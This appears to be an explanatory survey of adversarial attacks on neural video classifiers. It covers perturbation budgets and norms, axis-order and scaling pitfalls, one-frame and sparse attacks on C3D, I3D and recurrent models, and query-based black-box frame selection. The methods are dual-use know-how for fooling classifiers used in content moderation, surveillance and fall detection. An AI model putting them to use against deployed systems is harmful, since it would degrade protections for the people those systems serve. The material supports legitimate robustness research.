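# Adversarial attacks on video classifiers: how the shape of video governs perturbation limits and attack design

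## What does a video classifier take in, and what counts as an attack on it?

A video classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in a video and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "playing violin" or "shaking hands". An adversarial attack adds a small, computed change to the video so that the program returns a wrong label, while a person watching would still give the right one. Researchers first studied such attacks on still-image classifiers. Video adds a time axis, which gives the attacker many more numbers to alter. It also gives viewers another way to notice the change, because noise too faint to spot in one frame may flicker when the video plays.

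*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the robustness of video classifiers, lists content moderation and medical video analysis among their uses. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) adds surveillance and the detection of falls in homes for the elderly, where a wrong label can mean nobody notices an accident.

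### From file to label

C3D is a convenient example because its input is small and *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) describes each step of preparing it. Suppose the video comes from UCF-101, a collection of YouTube clips for research on action recognition, published in *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012). Its clips last 7.21 seconds on average, at 25 frames per second and 320×240 pixels. Software first decodes the compressed file into full pictures, about 180 for a clip of average length. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the decoded video holds about 41 million values.

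The network takes only a fraction of these. C3D's input is a clip of 16 consecutive frames, which covers 0.64 seconds at 25 frames per second. Tran and colleagues shrink each frame to 128×171 pixels and crop a 112×112 square from it. Other models spread their frames over the whole video. The STM network (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), for example, divides a video into 8 or 16 equal segments and takes one frame from each. Sixteen frames can therefore cover less than a second or the entire recording, and Chen and colleagues (2021) caution in *Deep Analysis of CNN Based Spatio Temporal Representations for Action Recognition* that a fair comparison between two models has to account for this choice. The choice also matters to an attacker, because changing a frame that the classifier skips has no effect.

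Normalisation comes next. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and most pipelines divide them by 255, subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation. Attack papers usually state their limits on the 0-to-1 scale, before the last two operations. With a common standard deviation of 0.225, a change of 0.03 on that scale becomes 0.13 after normalisation.

The network receives the video tensor, an array with axes for time, height, width and colour channel (T×H×W×C). C3D's input is 16×112×112×3, or 602,112 values. (Papers order the axes differently, and Tran and colleagues put the channels first, but the values are the same.) I3D, a later network that Carreira and Zisserman (2017) introduced in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, trains on 64 frames of 224×224 pixels, an input sixteen times as large.

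C3D's last layer, a softmax, gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores sum to 1. Since most videos are longer than one clip, the classifier must combine several sets of scores into one label. Tran and colleagues average the predictions for ten randomly chosen clips from each video. On Sports-1M, a set of 1.1 million sports videos, the version of C3D trained from scratch classified 44.9% of single clips and 60.0% of whole videos correctly. Averaging also weakens an attack, because an attacker who alters only one of the ten clips can change any class's average score by at most 0.1.

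A live stream has no end, so a classifier cannot wait for the whole video before averaging its scores. As Li and colleagues describe, systems for streams commonly slide a window along the incoming frames, compute scores at each position, and smooth each class's scores over time. The attacker therefore generally cannot predict where a clip begins.

### How models combine frames

The oldest approach runs an image classifier on each frame separately and pools the results, for instance by averaging. Pooling discards the order of the frames, so a video of a door opening and the same video in reverse give identical averages, and the model cannot tell opening from closing. This lowers accuracy on Something-Something, a dataset in which order matters a great deal. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison on that dataset, Temporal Segment Networks (TSN), a model of this kind, reached 19.7% accuracy with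 8 frames and only 19.9% with 16, while a version of I3D reached 41.6%. A recurrent layer takes order into account by processing the frames one after another and updating an internal state with each one. Carreira and Zisserman tested such a design by putting an LSTM, a recurrent layer that can retain information over long stretches, on top of an image network. They kept every fifth frame and took the label from the output at the last one.

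3D convolution mixes neighbouring frames from the first layer on. An image network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across height and width and computes a weighted sum at each position. C3D's filters measure 3×3×3 and also slide along time, so each sum draws on three adjacent frames. Between these layers, pooling layers shrink the array until a single time step remains. Tran and colleagues varied the temporal depth of the filters on UCF-101 and found that a depth of three did best and a depth of one, which treats frames separately, did worst. Carreira and Zisserman built I3D by "inflating" an image network. They copied each two-dimensional filter N times along the time axis and divided the weights by N, so that a video of one repeated picture produces the same response as the picture did in the original network. They also trained a second copy on optical flow, an estimate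 of how far each pixel moves between frames, and averaged the two sets of predictions, which raised accuracy on the Kinetics dataset from 71.1% to 74.2%.

Video transformers, such as TimeSformer and Video Swin, cut the frames into small patches and represent each patch by a vector that also encodes its place and time. In every layer, self-attention compares the vectors in pairs, gives well-matched pairs a high weight, and updates each vector with a weighted sum of the others. A patch in the first frame can therefore affect a patch in the last frame within one layer, whereas 3×3×3 convolutions would need many layers. But this can take many comparisons, since eight frames of 224×224 pixels make 1,568 patches of 16×16 pixels and about 2.5 million pairs. To reduce this number, TimeSformer compares each patch first with those at the same position in other frames and then with those in its own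 frame. Video Swin compares patches only within small blocks of space and time, and shifts the blocks from layer to layer so that information can spread.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

In all three designs, a chain of differentiable operations connects the video tensor to the scores. Anyone who has the network can therefore compute how a slight change to any value in any frame would affect the scores, using the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights.

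Write x for the clean video tensor, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, y for its correct label, and f(x) for the scores, with normalisation counted as part of f. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, an array of the same shape as x. If x + δ receives a wrong label while δ stays within an agreed limit, x + δ is an adversarial example. The limit is the perturbation budget. In its commonest form, the L∞ norm, it caps the change to each individual value at ε:

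$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad 0\le x+\delta\le 1$$

L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. Li and colleagues minimise −log(1 − p), where p is that same score. This also drives p towards zero. Some attacks instead search for the smallest δ that changes the label.

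The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and minimises L(f(x + δ), t), which is harder because only that label counts. The literature uses "target" inconsistently. Li and colleagues' "target class" is the class of videos they want the system to misclassify, whatever wrong label it gives them.

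Gradient-sign methods solve the problem approximately. For a small δ, the loss changes by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all values i, where gᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with value i. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, whatever the size of gᵢ. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|. For C3D that sum has 602,112 terms, which helps explain how changes too small to see can together change the label.

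The approximation holds only close to the starting point, so stronger attacks take many short steps and compute the gradient afresh each time:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,L(f(x+\delta_k),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest limit and keeps x + δ within the valid pixel range. Plinskiy and colleagues use a budget of 8/255, which lets each value move up or down by at most 8 levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. With steps of 2 levels, a value of 200 reaches 208 after four upward steps. A fifth would take it to 210, so the projection sets it back to 208. A value of 250 stops at 255, the highest valid level, although the budget alone would permit 258.

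This procedure does not explicitly account for time. The gradient has the same shape as the video tensor, but the step treats a pixel in the first frame and one in the last the same way it treats two neighbouring pixels in the same frame.

### Access and success

Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. In the black-box case, the attacker can only send the model inputs, called queries, and read its outputs. Some systems return scores for all classes, so the attacker can learn, for example, that a trial change lowered the score for "playing violin" from 0.91 to 0.90, and build on that change. Others return only a hard label, the name of the top class, which would be "playing violin" both before and after the change. Plinskiy and colleagues allow 200 iterations for iterative black-box attacks and 20 for iterative white-box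 attacks.

Access to the model is separate from access to the video. Someone who uploads a file controls every frame of it. Li and colleagues, whose attack is white-box, also have to make the strong assumption that their attacker can intercept a live stream or has planted malware between the camera and the classifier, because knowing the network's weights doesn't give the attacker access to the video.

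The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, which older papers call the fooling rate or fooling ratio. Plinskiy and colleagues define it as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of videos the model classified correctly before the attack. Leaving out the other videos keeps the model's own mistakes from counting as successful attacks. The rate is a poor guide, though, to how useful the model remains. In the benchmark's averages, the network R(2+1)D labelled 46.96% of clean videos correctly and attacks changed 76.92% of those correct labels, leaving only 10.84% of all videos correctly labelled.

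### The datasets, and how far they depend on motion

Four datasets of short labelled videos recur in this research. UCF-101 has 13,320 clips of 101 human actions, many of them sports. HMDB-51, described in *HMDB* (Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues, 2011), has 6,766 clips of 51 actions from films and the web, though Serre Lab's current download page, *HMDB51*, gives 6,849. Kinetics-400, described in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017), has 306,245 clips in 400 classes, each clip about ten seconds long and from a different YouTube video. Jester, described in *The Jester Dataset* (Materzynska, Berger and colleagues), has 148,092 three-second recordings in 27 classes, nearly all of them hand gestures in front of a camera.

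Jester depends most on motion. Many of its gestures, such as pushing a hand in and pushing it out, look alike in a single frame, and its creators count only five gestures as static. Jiang and colleagues put the other three in a group of datasets where the background contributes a lot to the label. For example, one frame of a person on a horse is enough to identify "horse riding".

There is good evidence for grouping Kinetics this way. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could still name the action in a video after its frames were shuffled. By their criteria, chiefly a fall in accuracy of more than 40%, only 32 of the 400 classes needed the correct order. A different threshold would change the count, but the count would have to be much higher for Kinetics to be a test of motion. In *What Makes a Video a Video*, Huang and colleagues (2018)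 tested models, including C3D, by removing motion from the input while trying not to damage it in other ways. They estimated the effect of motion at 6% on UCF-101 and 5% on Kinetics, compared with 25% and 15% from cruder baselines.

HMDB-51 fits the group less well. Kuehne and colleagues argue that its classes differ mainly in motion rather than static poses. In a test on ten of its classes, the positions of a person's joints in one frame identified the action 35% of the time, while motion features from the whole clip identified it 54% of the time. However, joint positions leave out the background, which is what Jiang and colleagues were referring to, so the two judgements conflict less than they seem to.

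Because of these differences, a successful attack on Jester is better evidence that the attack disrupts the model's use of time than a successful attack on UCF-101 or Kinetics. On those two datasets, a perturbation may succeed by corrupting the appearance of the frames, without disturbing anything the model has learned about movement.

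## What is lost when a video is treated as one long vector?

C3D's input is an array of 16×112×112×3 values, which a program can also store as a list of 602,112 numbers. Haghjooei and Rezghi (2025) argue in *TenAd* that existing attacks on video classifiers treat the video as a list like this and ignore its structure. Flattening by itself loses no information, because anyone who knows the lengths and order of the axes can rebuild the array. An attack loses something only if it ignores the axes when they could have helped define its perturbation budget or guide its search.

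Haghjooei and Rezghi's criticism is also too broad. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) had already confined perturbations to chosen frames, and *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) adds the same colour offset to every pixel of a frame. The criticism is more justified for attacks on key frames, which typically still search over every pixel in the frames they choose.

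### Norms and gradient steps

Most perturbation budgets use a p-norm. For a video tensor, Pony and colleagues write it as a sum over all four axes:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W}\sum_{c=1}^{C}|\delta_{thwc}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the norm is the total size of all the changes, and with p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. As p grows, it approaches the size of the largest single change, which is the L∞ norm. The formula has four summation signs, but the order of addition doesn't affect the total, so flattening the perturbation into one long vector leaves its norm unchanged.

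Flattening a video doesn't change the gradient steps either. The vector has to be folded back into an array before the network can process it, but folding only rearranges the values, so each value has the same gradient in both forms. A gradient-sign step turns each gradient into +α or −α, regardless of its neighbours. Under an L2 budget, the best small step follows the gradient, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The attack scales that gradient by its L2 norm, which flattening doesn't change. Projecting back into the budget either clips values one by one (L∞) or shrinks them all by the same factor (L2). From the same starting point, attacking the vector and attacking the array produce the same adversarial video.

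A flat-vector attack can still exploit motion. C3D's filters combine adjacent frames, so the gradient at a pixel in frame 5 depends on what frames 4 and 6 contain. But the attack has no rule about how the perturbation may vary from one frame to the next.

### Equal norms, different videos

If the C3D input has pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and no values are clipped, adding 8/255 to every value of a single frame gives an L2 norm of √37,632 × 8/255, or about 6.09. Adding 2/255 to every value of all 16 frames gives the same norm, √602,112 × 2/255. The second change is a quarter of the size but covers 16 times as many values, and the L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values changed.

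| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8/255 in one frame | 1,181 | 6.09 | 8/255 |
| +2/255 in all 16 frames | 4,722 | 6.09 | 2/255 |
| +2/255 and −2/255 in alternate frames | 4,722 | 6.09 | 2/255 |

The L1 and L∞ norms distinguish the one-frame change from the steady brightening, but they rank them in opposite orders. No p-norm distinguishes the steady brightening from the alternating version, because the formula uses only the size of each change, not its sign. On screen, the steady version makes the whole clip brighter by less than 1% of the pixel range. In the alternating version, every pixel's offset from the clean video shifts by 4 levels at each new frame, which at 25 frames per second produces a flicker of 12.5 cycles per second.

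Reordering the frames of a perturbation has no effect on its norms either. If its 16 frames all differ, they can stand in about 21 trillion orders, and every p-norm is the same for all of them. One order might be a slow fade from dark to light and another a rapid jitter. The classifier's output can differ too, so a perturbation that fools C3D in one order may fail in another. (Even for a model that averages separate frames, moving the perturbation while the video stays put pairs each frame with different noise.)

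A limit has to refer to the time axis to separate such cases. Wei and colleagues' l2,1 norm adds up the L2 norms of the individual frames, giving 6.09 for the one-frame change and 24.3 for the steady brightening. Pony and colleagues penalise roughness, the change in the perturbation between frames.

### Budgets and clip length

If an attacker changes each of N values by ε, the L∞ norm is ε however long the clip is, but the L2 norm is ε√N. A change of 2/255 throughout has an L2 norm of 6.09 over 16 frames of C3D's size and 12.2 over 64 frames. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give the general rule for an input of d values:

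$$\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_\infty\,d^{1/p}$$

An L1 budget therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of frames, and an L2 budget in proportion to the square root of that number. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this scaling keeps the average signal-to-noise ratio constant, and suggest that it could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. Their argument was about images of different sizes. It is incomplete for video because the steady and alternating changes above have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

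Because of this rule, an L2 budget from work on images also cannot be reused unchanged for video. A budget of 3 for a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, allows a change of about 2 brightness levels (out of 255) per value if spread evenly. Over a 64-frame clip for I3D at the same resolution, it allows only a quarter of a level. An 8-bit file stores whole levels, so rounding would erase a perturbation spread that thinly, and the classifier might look robust only because the budget was so small.

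Multiplying the budget by √64, to 24, restores the 2 levels per value only if the attacker spreads the change evenly across the video. An attacker who puts all 24 into one frame can change each value in that frame by about 16 levels, eight times what the image budget allowed. A researcher who wants each frame to stay as close to the original as in the image experiment needs a separate limit for each frame, or an L∞ limit.

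An L∞ limit needs no conversion, but the same ε may still do more damage in a longer clip because the attacker can change more values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for common networks before training, the effect of a small L∞ attack on the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. In their experiments the growth persisted after training, though strong regularisation (a penalty on large gradients) weakened and eventually removed it. If the same rule applies to added frames, making a clip four times as long would double the effect, but they varied only the size of images, not the length of videos.

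### How many values the attacker can choose

A structured perturbation has fewer free values, meaning numbers the attacker can set independently. For the C3D input the counts are:

| Restriction | Free values | Share of the full clip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16×112×112×3 = 602,112 | 100% |
| One frame only | 112×112×3 = 37,632 | 6.25% |
| One pattern repeated in every frame | 112×112×3 = 37,632 | 6.25% |
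| Rank-1 | 16+112+112+3 = 243 | 0.04% |
| One colour offset per frame | 16×3 = 48 | 0.008% |

TenAd searches for rank-1 perturbations, which multiply one vector per axis, so each value is a product of four numbers. The four vectors contain 243 numbers but allow only 240 independent choices, because doubling one vector and halving another gives the same perturbation. The 48 colour offsets can tint one frame red and the next blue, which a rank-1 perturbation can't do because it keeps the same proportions of red, green and blue everywhere. The offsets are therefore not a special case of rank-1, even though there are fewer of them.

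Two restrictions can leave an attacker the same number of values to choose but differ in how much they let the attacker raise the loss. Under an L∞ budget, a one-frame attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient sizes in that frame. A repeated pattern reaches all 16 frames, but it must make the same change in every frame at a given pixel position and colour, so its effect there depends on the signed sum of the 16 gradients. If those gradients all have the same sign and the frames matter equally, the repeated pattern raises the loss 16 times as much as the one-frame attack. If their signs are random, the gradients mostly cancel and the repeated pattern raises the loss only about three times as much.

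Having fewer free values makes the search less work mainly for a black-box attacker. With white-box access, one backward pass through the network gives all 602,112 gradients. A black-box attacker who tests one value at a time needs 602,113 queries to estimate the full gradient once, but only 49 for the colour offsets. Both counts include one query for the unchanged video. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) notes that videos often have a hundred times as many values as images, and its attack, V-BAD, estimates the gradient only within a chosen subspace. The ratio of video values to image values depends heavily on the model. C3D's input is only four times as large as a 224×224 image, whereas I3D's 64-frame input is 64 times as large.

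Restricting a perturbation's structure, for example by requiring low rank, may exclude the smallest successful change. Every restricted perturbation is also a possible perturbation of the full clip, so the smallest successful one can't be smaller, in the same norm, than the smallest found without the restriction by an ideal search. Haghjooei and Rezghi acknowledge that low rank doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation. In practice, however, a black-box attacker with a limited number of queries may never get near the unrestricted optimum, and a restricted search can then find a smaller change than an unrestricted one.

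Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured the price on image classifiers. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures they drew a random subset of the input values, let a multi-step gradient attack change only those, and recorded how often the network ResNet50 gave a wrong label. (Pictures it misclassified before the attack counted too.) Smaller subsets required larger budgets, and the results for different subset sizes nearly coincided when Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against a single quantity:

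$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Here dim X is the number of input values, dim V is the number the attacker can choose, and q is 1 for an L∞ budget and 2 for an L2 budget. An attack on one frame out of 16 would therefore need an L∞ budget 16 times as large to match the success rate of an attack on all 16. A budget of 8/255 would rise to 128/255, about half the brightness range. An L2 budget would need to be only four times as large. The L∞ figure follows from the gradient sum in the last section, because a random sixteenth of the values contributes about a sixteenth of the total.

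These figures are a guide to random restrictions, but attackers don't choose at random. Godfrey and colleagues note that specific subspaces can do better. A frame that strongly affects the label has larger gradients than the others, so attacking it takes a smaller perturbation than the formula predicts. For a random 48-dimensional subspace of C3D's input, the formula predicts an L2 budget 112 times as large as for the full clip. Yet when Pony and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each test video, using 270 colour offsets for a clip of 90 frames, they changed I3D's label for every video. The sum of two rank-1 perturbations usually isn't rank-1, so these perturbations don't form a subspace and the formula doesn't apply to them.

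### When the axes are in the wrong order

An attack that uses the axes can also use the wrong one, because papers order them differently. Wei and colleagues use time, width, height and colour, while Haghjooei and Rezghi put time last. If a program flattens the C3D array with the last axis varying fastest, the first 37,632 entries are the whole first frame in Wei and colleagues' order, but seven columns of pixels from all 16 frames in Haghjooei and Rezghi's.

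The order of a video's dimensions can change within a single piece of software. The preprocessing for PyTorch's *r3d_18*, a 3D convolutional network, takes videos with time before colour and returns them with colour before time, according to its documentation. In the PyTorch forum thread *Help with mc3_18 model*, a user had assumed the tensor still had time first, and a reply explained that the 3D convolution layer requires colour first.

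Suppose a researcher tries to perturb only the first frame of a video by changing the entries at position 0 of the array's first axis. If the array stores colour before time, the code changes the red channel of all 16 frames, or 200,704 values. It runs without an error, so the researcher may report a one-frame attack. The same mistake can happen with the frame saliency attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion*, which perturbs the most influential frames first. By default, it treats axis 1, counting from 0, as time. In a batch of videos with colour before time, axis 1 is colour, so the attack would rank the three colour channels as if they were frames unless the user sets the time axis to 2.

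A less obvious error is to apply a per-frame limit to the wrong dimension. Suppose the intended limit is an L2 norm of 1.52 for each frame, enough to change every value by 2/255. The total over 16 frames can then reach 6.09. If the code instead applies the limit to each of the three colour channels across all frames, the total can reach only 2.64, so the attack as a whole is weaker than intended. But all of that 2.64 can fall in one frame, exceeding the intended limit of 1.52.

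Some mistakes in handling a video's axes are easy to notice. The documentation of another attack library, Foolbox's *Examples*, includes an image example that applies three colour averages along the third axis from the end. In a video with colour before time, that axis is time, and the program will normally stop because three averages don't match 16 frames. Reshaping an array instead of swapping its axes causes no such mismatch, because the number of values is still right. It scrambles the perturbation, and checking the norm won't reveal the mistake, because reordering values leaves every p-norm unchanged.

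### When the budget is on the wrong scale

The actual change a budget permits also depends on the scale of the pixel values. The table gives this change for a budget of 8/255 on different scales.

| Scale of the values | Permitted change, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8 |
| −1 to 1, as in Pony and colleagues' I3D experiments | 4 |
| Normalised as for PyTorch's r3d_18 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
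| 0 to 255 | 0.03 |

The normalised figure is 8 multiplied by the standard deviations that PyTorch lists for the three colours, which lie between 0.217 and 0.228. An attacker who applies the budget after normalisation therefore makes less than a quarter of the intended change, and the model appears more robust than it is. Pony and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reporting perturbation sizes as percentages of the full pixel range.

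Errors in the other direction make a model look weaker. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) gives its budgets as 4 and 12, which make sense as brightness levels because a budget of 4 on a 0-to-1 scale would be no limit. Its fitted formula for the best step size in a multi-step attack is about 0.2(ε + 1), where ε is the budget, so a budget of 4 gives a step of 1 level. Because of the added 1, the formula works only in those units. Entering 4/255 gives a step of 0.203, or 52 levels, which is thirteen times the whole budget.

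Clipping to the wrong range can change a video even when the perturbation is zero. Normalised red values for r3d_18 run from about −1.9 to 2.5. If an attack clips them to the range from 0 to 1, it raises every below-average value to the average and lowers every value above 1 to 1. Any label that changes as a result is wrongly counted as a successful attack. Running the attack with a budget of zero reveals this mistake, since no label should change. Plinskiy and colleagues include normalisation, perturbation budget and clip length among the choices that can affect reported robustness as much as the model does, and their benchmark records the budget and clip-sampling settings for every run.

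An example in TenAd may involve a scaling error of this kind. Haghjooei and Rezghi describe adding a constant such as 256 to every value of a video, after which the classifier gave wrong labels although the frames looked almost the same. They conclude that norms measure visibility poorly. The steady and alternating perturbations support that conclusion, but this example probably doesn't. On a 0-to-255 scale, adding 256 and clipping would turn every frame white. The frames could still look unchanged if the viewing software rescaled their brightness, or if 8-bit arithmetic returned each value to its original, but then the classifier would have received different values from those displayed.

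## How few frames does an attacker have to change?

With white-box access, an attacker often needs to change only one frame of a clip. Black-box attackers usually change more, and one published attack that selects "key frames" still changes about three quarters of the clip. The minimum number depends mainly on how the network combines frames and how large a change the attacker accepts in each.

### A norm that empties whole frames

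An attacker who wants to leave most frames clean needs a measure of size that rises when the change spreads over more of them. The l2,1 norm of Wei and colleagues, the sum of the frames' L2 norms, does this:

$$\|\delta\|_{2,1}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{h,w,c}\delta_{thwc}^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

At a fixed L2 norm, spreading a change evenly over T frames multiplies the l2,1 norm by √T, which is why the l2,1 norm in the last section's example rises from 6.09 for one frame to 24.3 for all 16.

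Suppose an attack minimises λ times the l2,1 norm minus the classifier's loss, where λ is the weight on the norm. Shrinking the perturbation in one frame by one unit of L2 norm reduces the first term by λ, however small that perturbation already is. It also reduces the classifier's loss by about ‖gₜ‖₂, the L2 norm of the gradient in that frame. If ‖gₜ‖₂ is below λ, the attack therefore shrinks the frame's perturbation to zero. With a squared L2 norm, the reduction in the first term gets smaller as the perturbation shrinks, so a frame with a weak gradient keeps a faint perturbation. Under the l2,1 norm, pixels with weak gradients inside a perturbed frame also keep faint perturbations, so the attack changes nearly all of a frame or none of it.

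A fixed budget leads to the same result. The most effective small perturbation under an l2,1 budget changes only the frame with the largest gradient norm, whereas under an L2 budget it is spread over the frames in proportion to their gradient norms.

In practice the frames don't become perfectly clean. Wei and colleagues' optimiser reduced the perturbation in the last frames of their videos almost to zero. They started it at 0.0001 in every position because the norm has no derivative at zero and the software returned invalid numbers there.

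### Masking all but the first frames

To guarantee clean frames, Wei and colleagues add a temporal mask M. It has the same shape as the video, with ones throughout the frames that the attack may change and zeros throughout the others. For a single video, their objective is:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\,\|M\odot\delta\|_{2,1}-\log\big(1-p_y(x+M\odot\delta)\big)$$

Here ⊙ multiplies two arrays value by value, and p_y is the score for the correct class. The second term is the loss that Li and colleagues also minimise. Wherever M is zero, the perturbation affects neither term.

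They tested the attack on 40-frame videos from UCF-101, against an image network followed by a recurrent layer.

| Frames perturbed | Attack success rate | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The mask always kept the first frames of the video, so the 59.7% is the success rate for the opening frame. An attacker who picked the most influential frame might do better.

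The last column is harder to interpret because Wei and colleagues divide by "the number of pixels" without saying whether that includes clean frames. If it does, the single perturbed frame changes by 77 on average, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale, which anyone would see. If it doesn't, the frame changes by about 2, which is more likely because the frames printed in the paper look unchanged. Either way, the total change was larger when the attack perturbed 8 frames instead of 40, by a factor of 8.8 if clean frames count and 1.8 if they don't.

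What the attacker clearly saves is computation. One iteration took 2.85 seconds with all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds with one.

### How a change reaches clean frames

A recurrent layer updates its state hₜ from the previous state and the features zₜ of the current frame:

$$h_t=F(h_{t-1},\,z_t)$$

If the attacker changes only frame 1, z₁ and h₁ change. The second state then changes too, although frame 2 is clean, and so do the states after it. Wei and colleagues call this propagation. In their examples, the network mislabeled later, unperturbed frames. The effect can wear off, though. In one of four videos whose first 8 frames they perturbed, the correct label came back for the last 4 frames.

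How fast a perturbation's effect fades depends on the recurrent layer. If each update preserved 90% of a small disturbance, less than 2% would remain after 39 updates, but if each preserved 99%, about two thirds would remain. The gates that give LSTM layers, and the similar GRU layers, their long memory also help to preserve a perturbation. With the first 20 of 40 frames perturbed, the attack fooled classifiers with either of these layers every time, and those with a plain recurrent layer 95.2% of the time.

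The success rate was lowest, at 87.3%, when Wei and colleagues replaced the recurrent layer with average pooling. Pooling carries no state from one frame to the next, so each clean frame contributes the same features as before the attack, and the perturbed frames have to outweigh them. The perturbed frames made up half of the average in this test. A single perturbed frame would make up only a fortieth, so the gap in success rate between pooling and recurrence would probably be much wider in a one-frame attack.

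Because perturbations propagate to later frames, an attacker can also compute them on a short clip instead of the whole video. Wei and colleagues cut out the first 20 frames, computed a perturbation for those alone, and put them back into the full video. The ordinary L2 norm worked better here than the l2,1 norm, which left the last of the 20 frames unperturbed, so less carried over into the rest of the video.

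### One frame in a 3D network

One frame can also be enough to fool 3D networks, which have no recurrent state. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) perturbed each frame of a 32-frame clip in turn, using 30 gradient-sign steps on 4,000 videos from Kinetics-400. They attacked a version of I3D, ir-CSN (a deeper 3D network whose convolutions need less computation) and SlowFast, which runs two networks side by side at different frame rates.

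In I3D, the attack succeeded far more often on frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31 than on the frames between them, because the first two layers give those frames the most weight. The first layer computes one output for every second frame, from a window of five frames. The average sizes of its weights across the window are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so each output depends mostly on the last frame in its window. The next layer keeps only every second output, leaving eight, whose windows end at frames 3, 7, 11 and so on. As a result, a change to frame 7 enters the network with about ten times the weight of a change to frame 4.

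SlowFast had a similar pattern for a different reason. One of its two networks takes all 32 frames and the other takes every fourth, so only frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29 reach both. ir-CSN, whose early layers don't skip frames, was vulnerable at every position, and somewhat more so near the ends of the clip.

Hwang and colleagues then attacked only the most vulnerable position in each network. The table gives the success rate at each budget, measured in brightness levels out of 255.

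| Network | Frame | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 29 | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 1 | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

Wei and colleagues' attack, run on the same networks for comparison, got 81%, 72% and 68%. The one-frame attack is clearly better at 4 levels or more. At 2 levels, the two do about equally well on I3D and SlowFast, and the older attack does better on ir-CSN.

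An attacker can find the vulnerable positions without gradients. Adding random noise of up to 64 levels to one frame at a time revealed the same positions, and 100 clips were enough. For a 32-frame input, that takes 3,200 queries, which the attacker has to make only once per network. But the attacker also has to know which frame of the file will become frame 31 of the clip. If the system averages its scores over ten clips, a single perturbed frame may affect only one clip.

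### Letting the gradient choose

The best frame may also depend on the video. In *Sparse Adversarial Attack for Video via Gradient-Based Keyframe Selection*, Xu, Liu and colleagues rank frames with a single backward pass through the network. They compute how strongly each frame's features affect the score, then take the top-ranked frames until these account for 30% of the total weight, so the number of key frames varies from video to video.

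On UCF-101, this attack needed an average of 114 iterations to fool C3D, compared with 144 for a fixed choice of frames and 163 for choosing the frames that differ most from their neighbours. The last method did worse than the fixed choice in all four untargeted tests, though only slightly in one, so frames with a lot of movement are a poor guess at which frames matter to a classifier. Xu and colleagues also observed that the important frames changed during longer attacks, as the perturbation grew, so a ranking based on the clean video can become outdated.

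*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks via Superpixel-Based Jacobian Computation* (2022) also uses gradients to choose which pixels to change within the chosen frames. One of its examples turns "TaiChi" into "GolfSwing" by changing a few pixels in one frame. Its white-box attack fooled the model every time in three of four tests and 96% of the time in the fourth, while changing only hundreds of pixels per video. But the change to each pixel can be large, because the attack may push it to the darkest or brightest value in its frame.

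### Choosing frames by query

A black-box attacker must query the model to learn which frames matter. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, start with a second video that the model puts in a different class. Their first perturbation is the difference between the two videos, so adding all of it produces the second video. For each frame in turn, they remove the perturbation from that frame only and query the model. If the model still gives the wrong label with a high score, the frame matters little. They then try restoring clean frames, starting with the least important, and keep a smaller set of perturbed frames if the label stays wrong and the average change stays within a bound. After that, they shrink the remaining perturbation using gradients estimated from queries.

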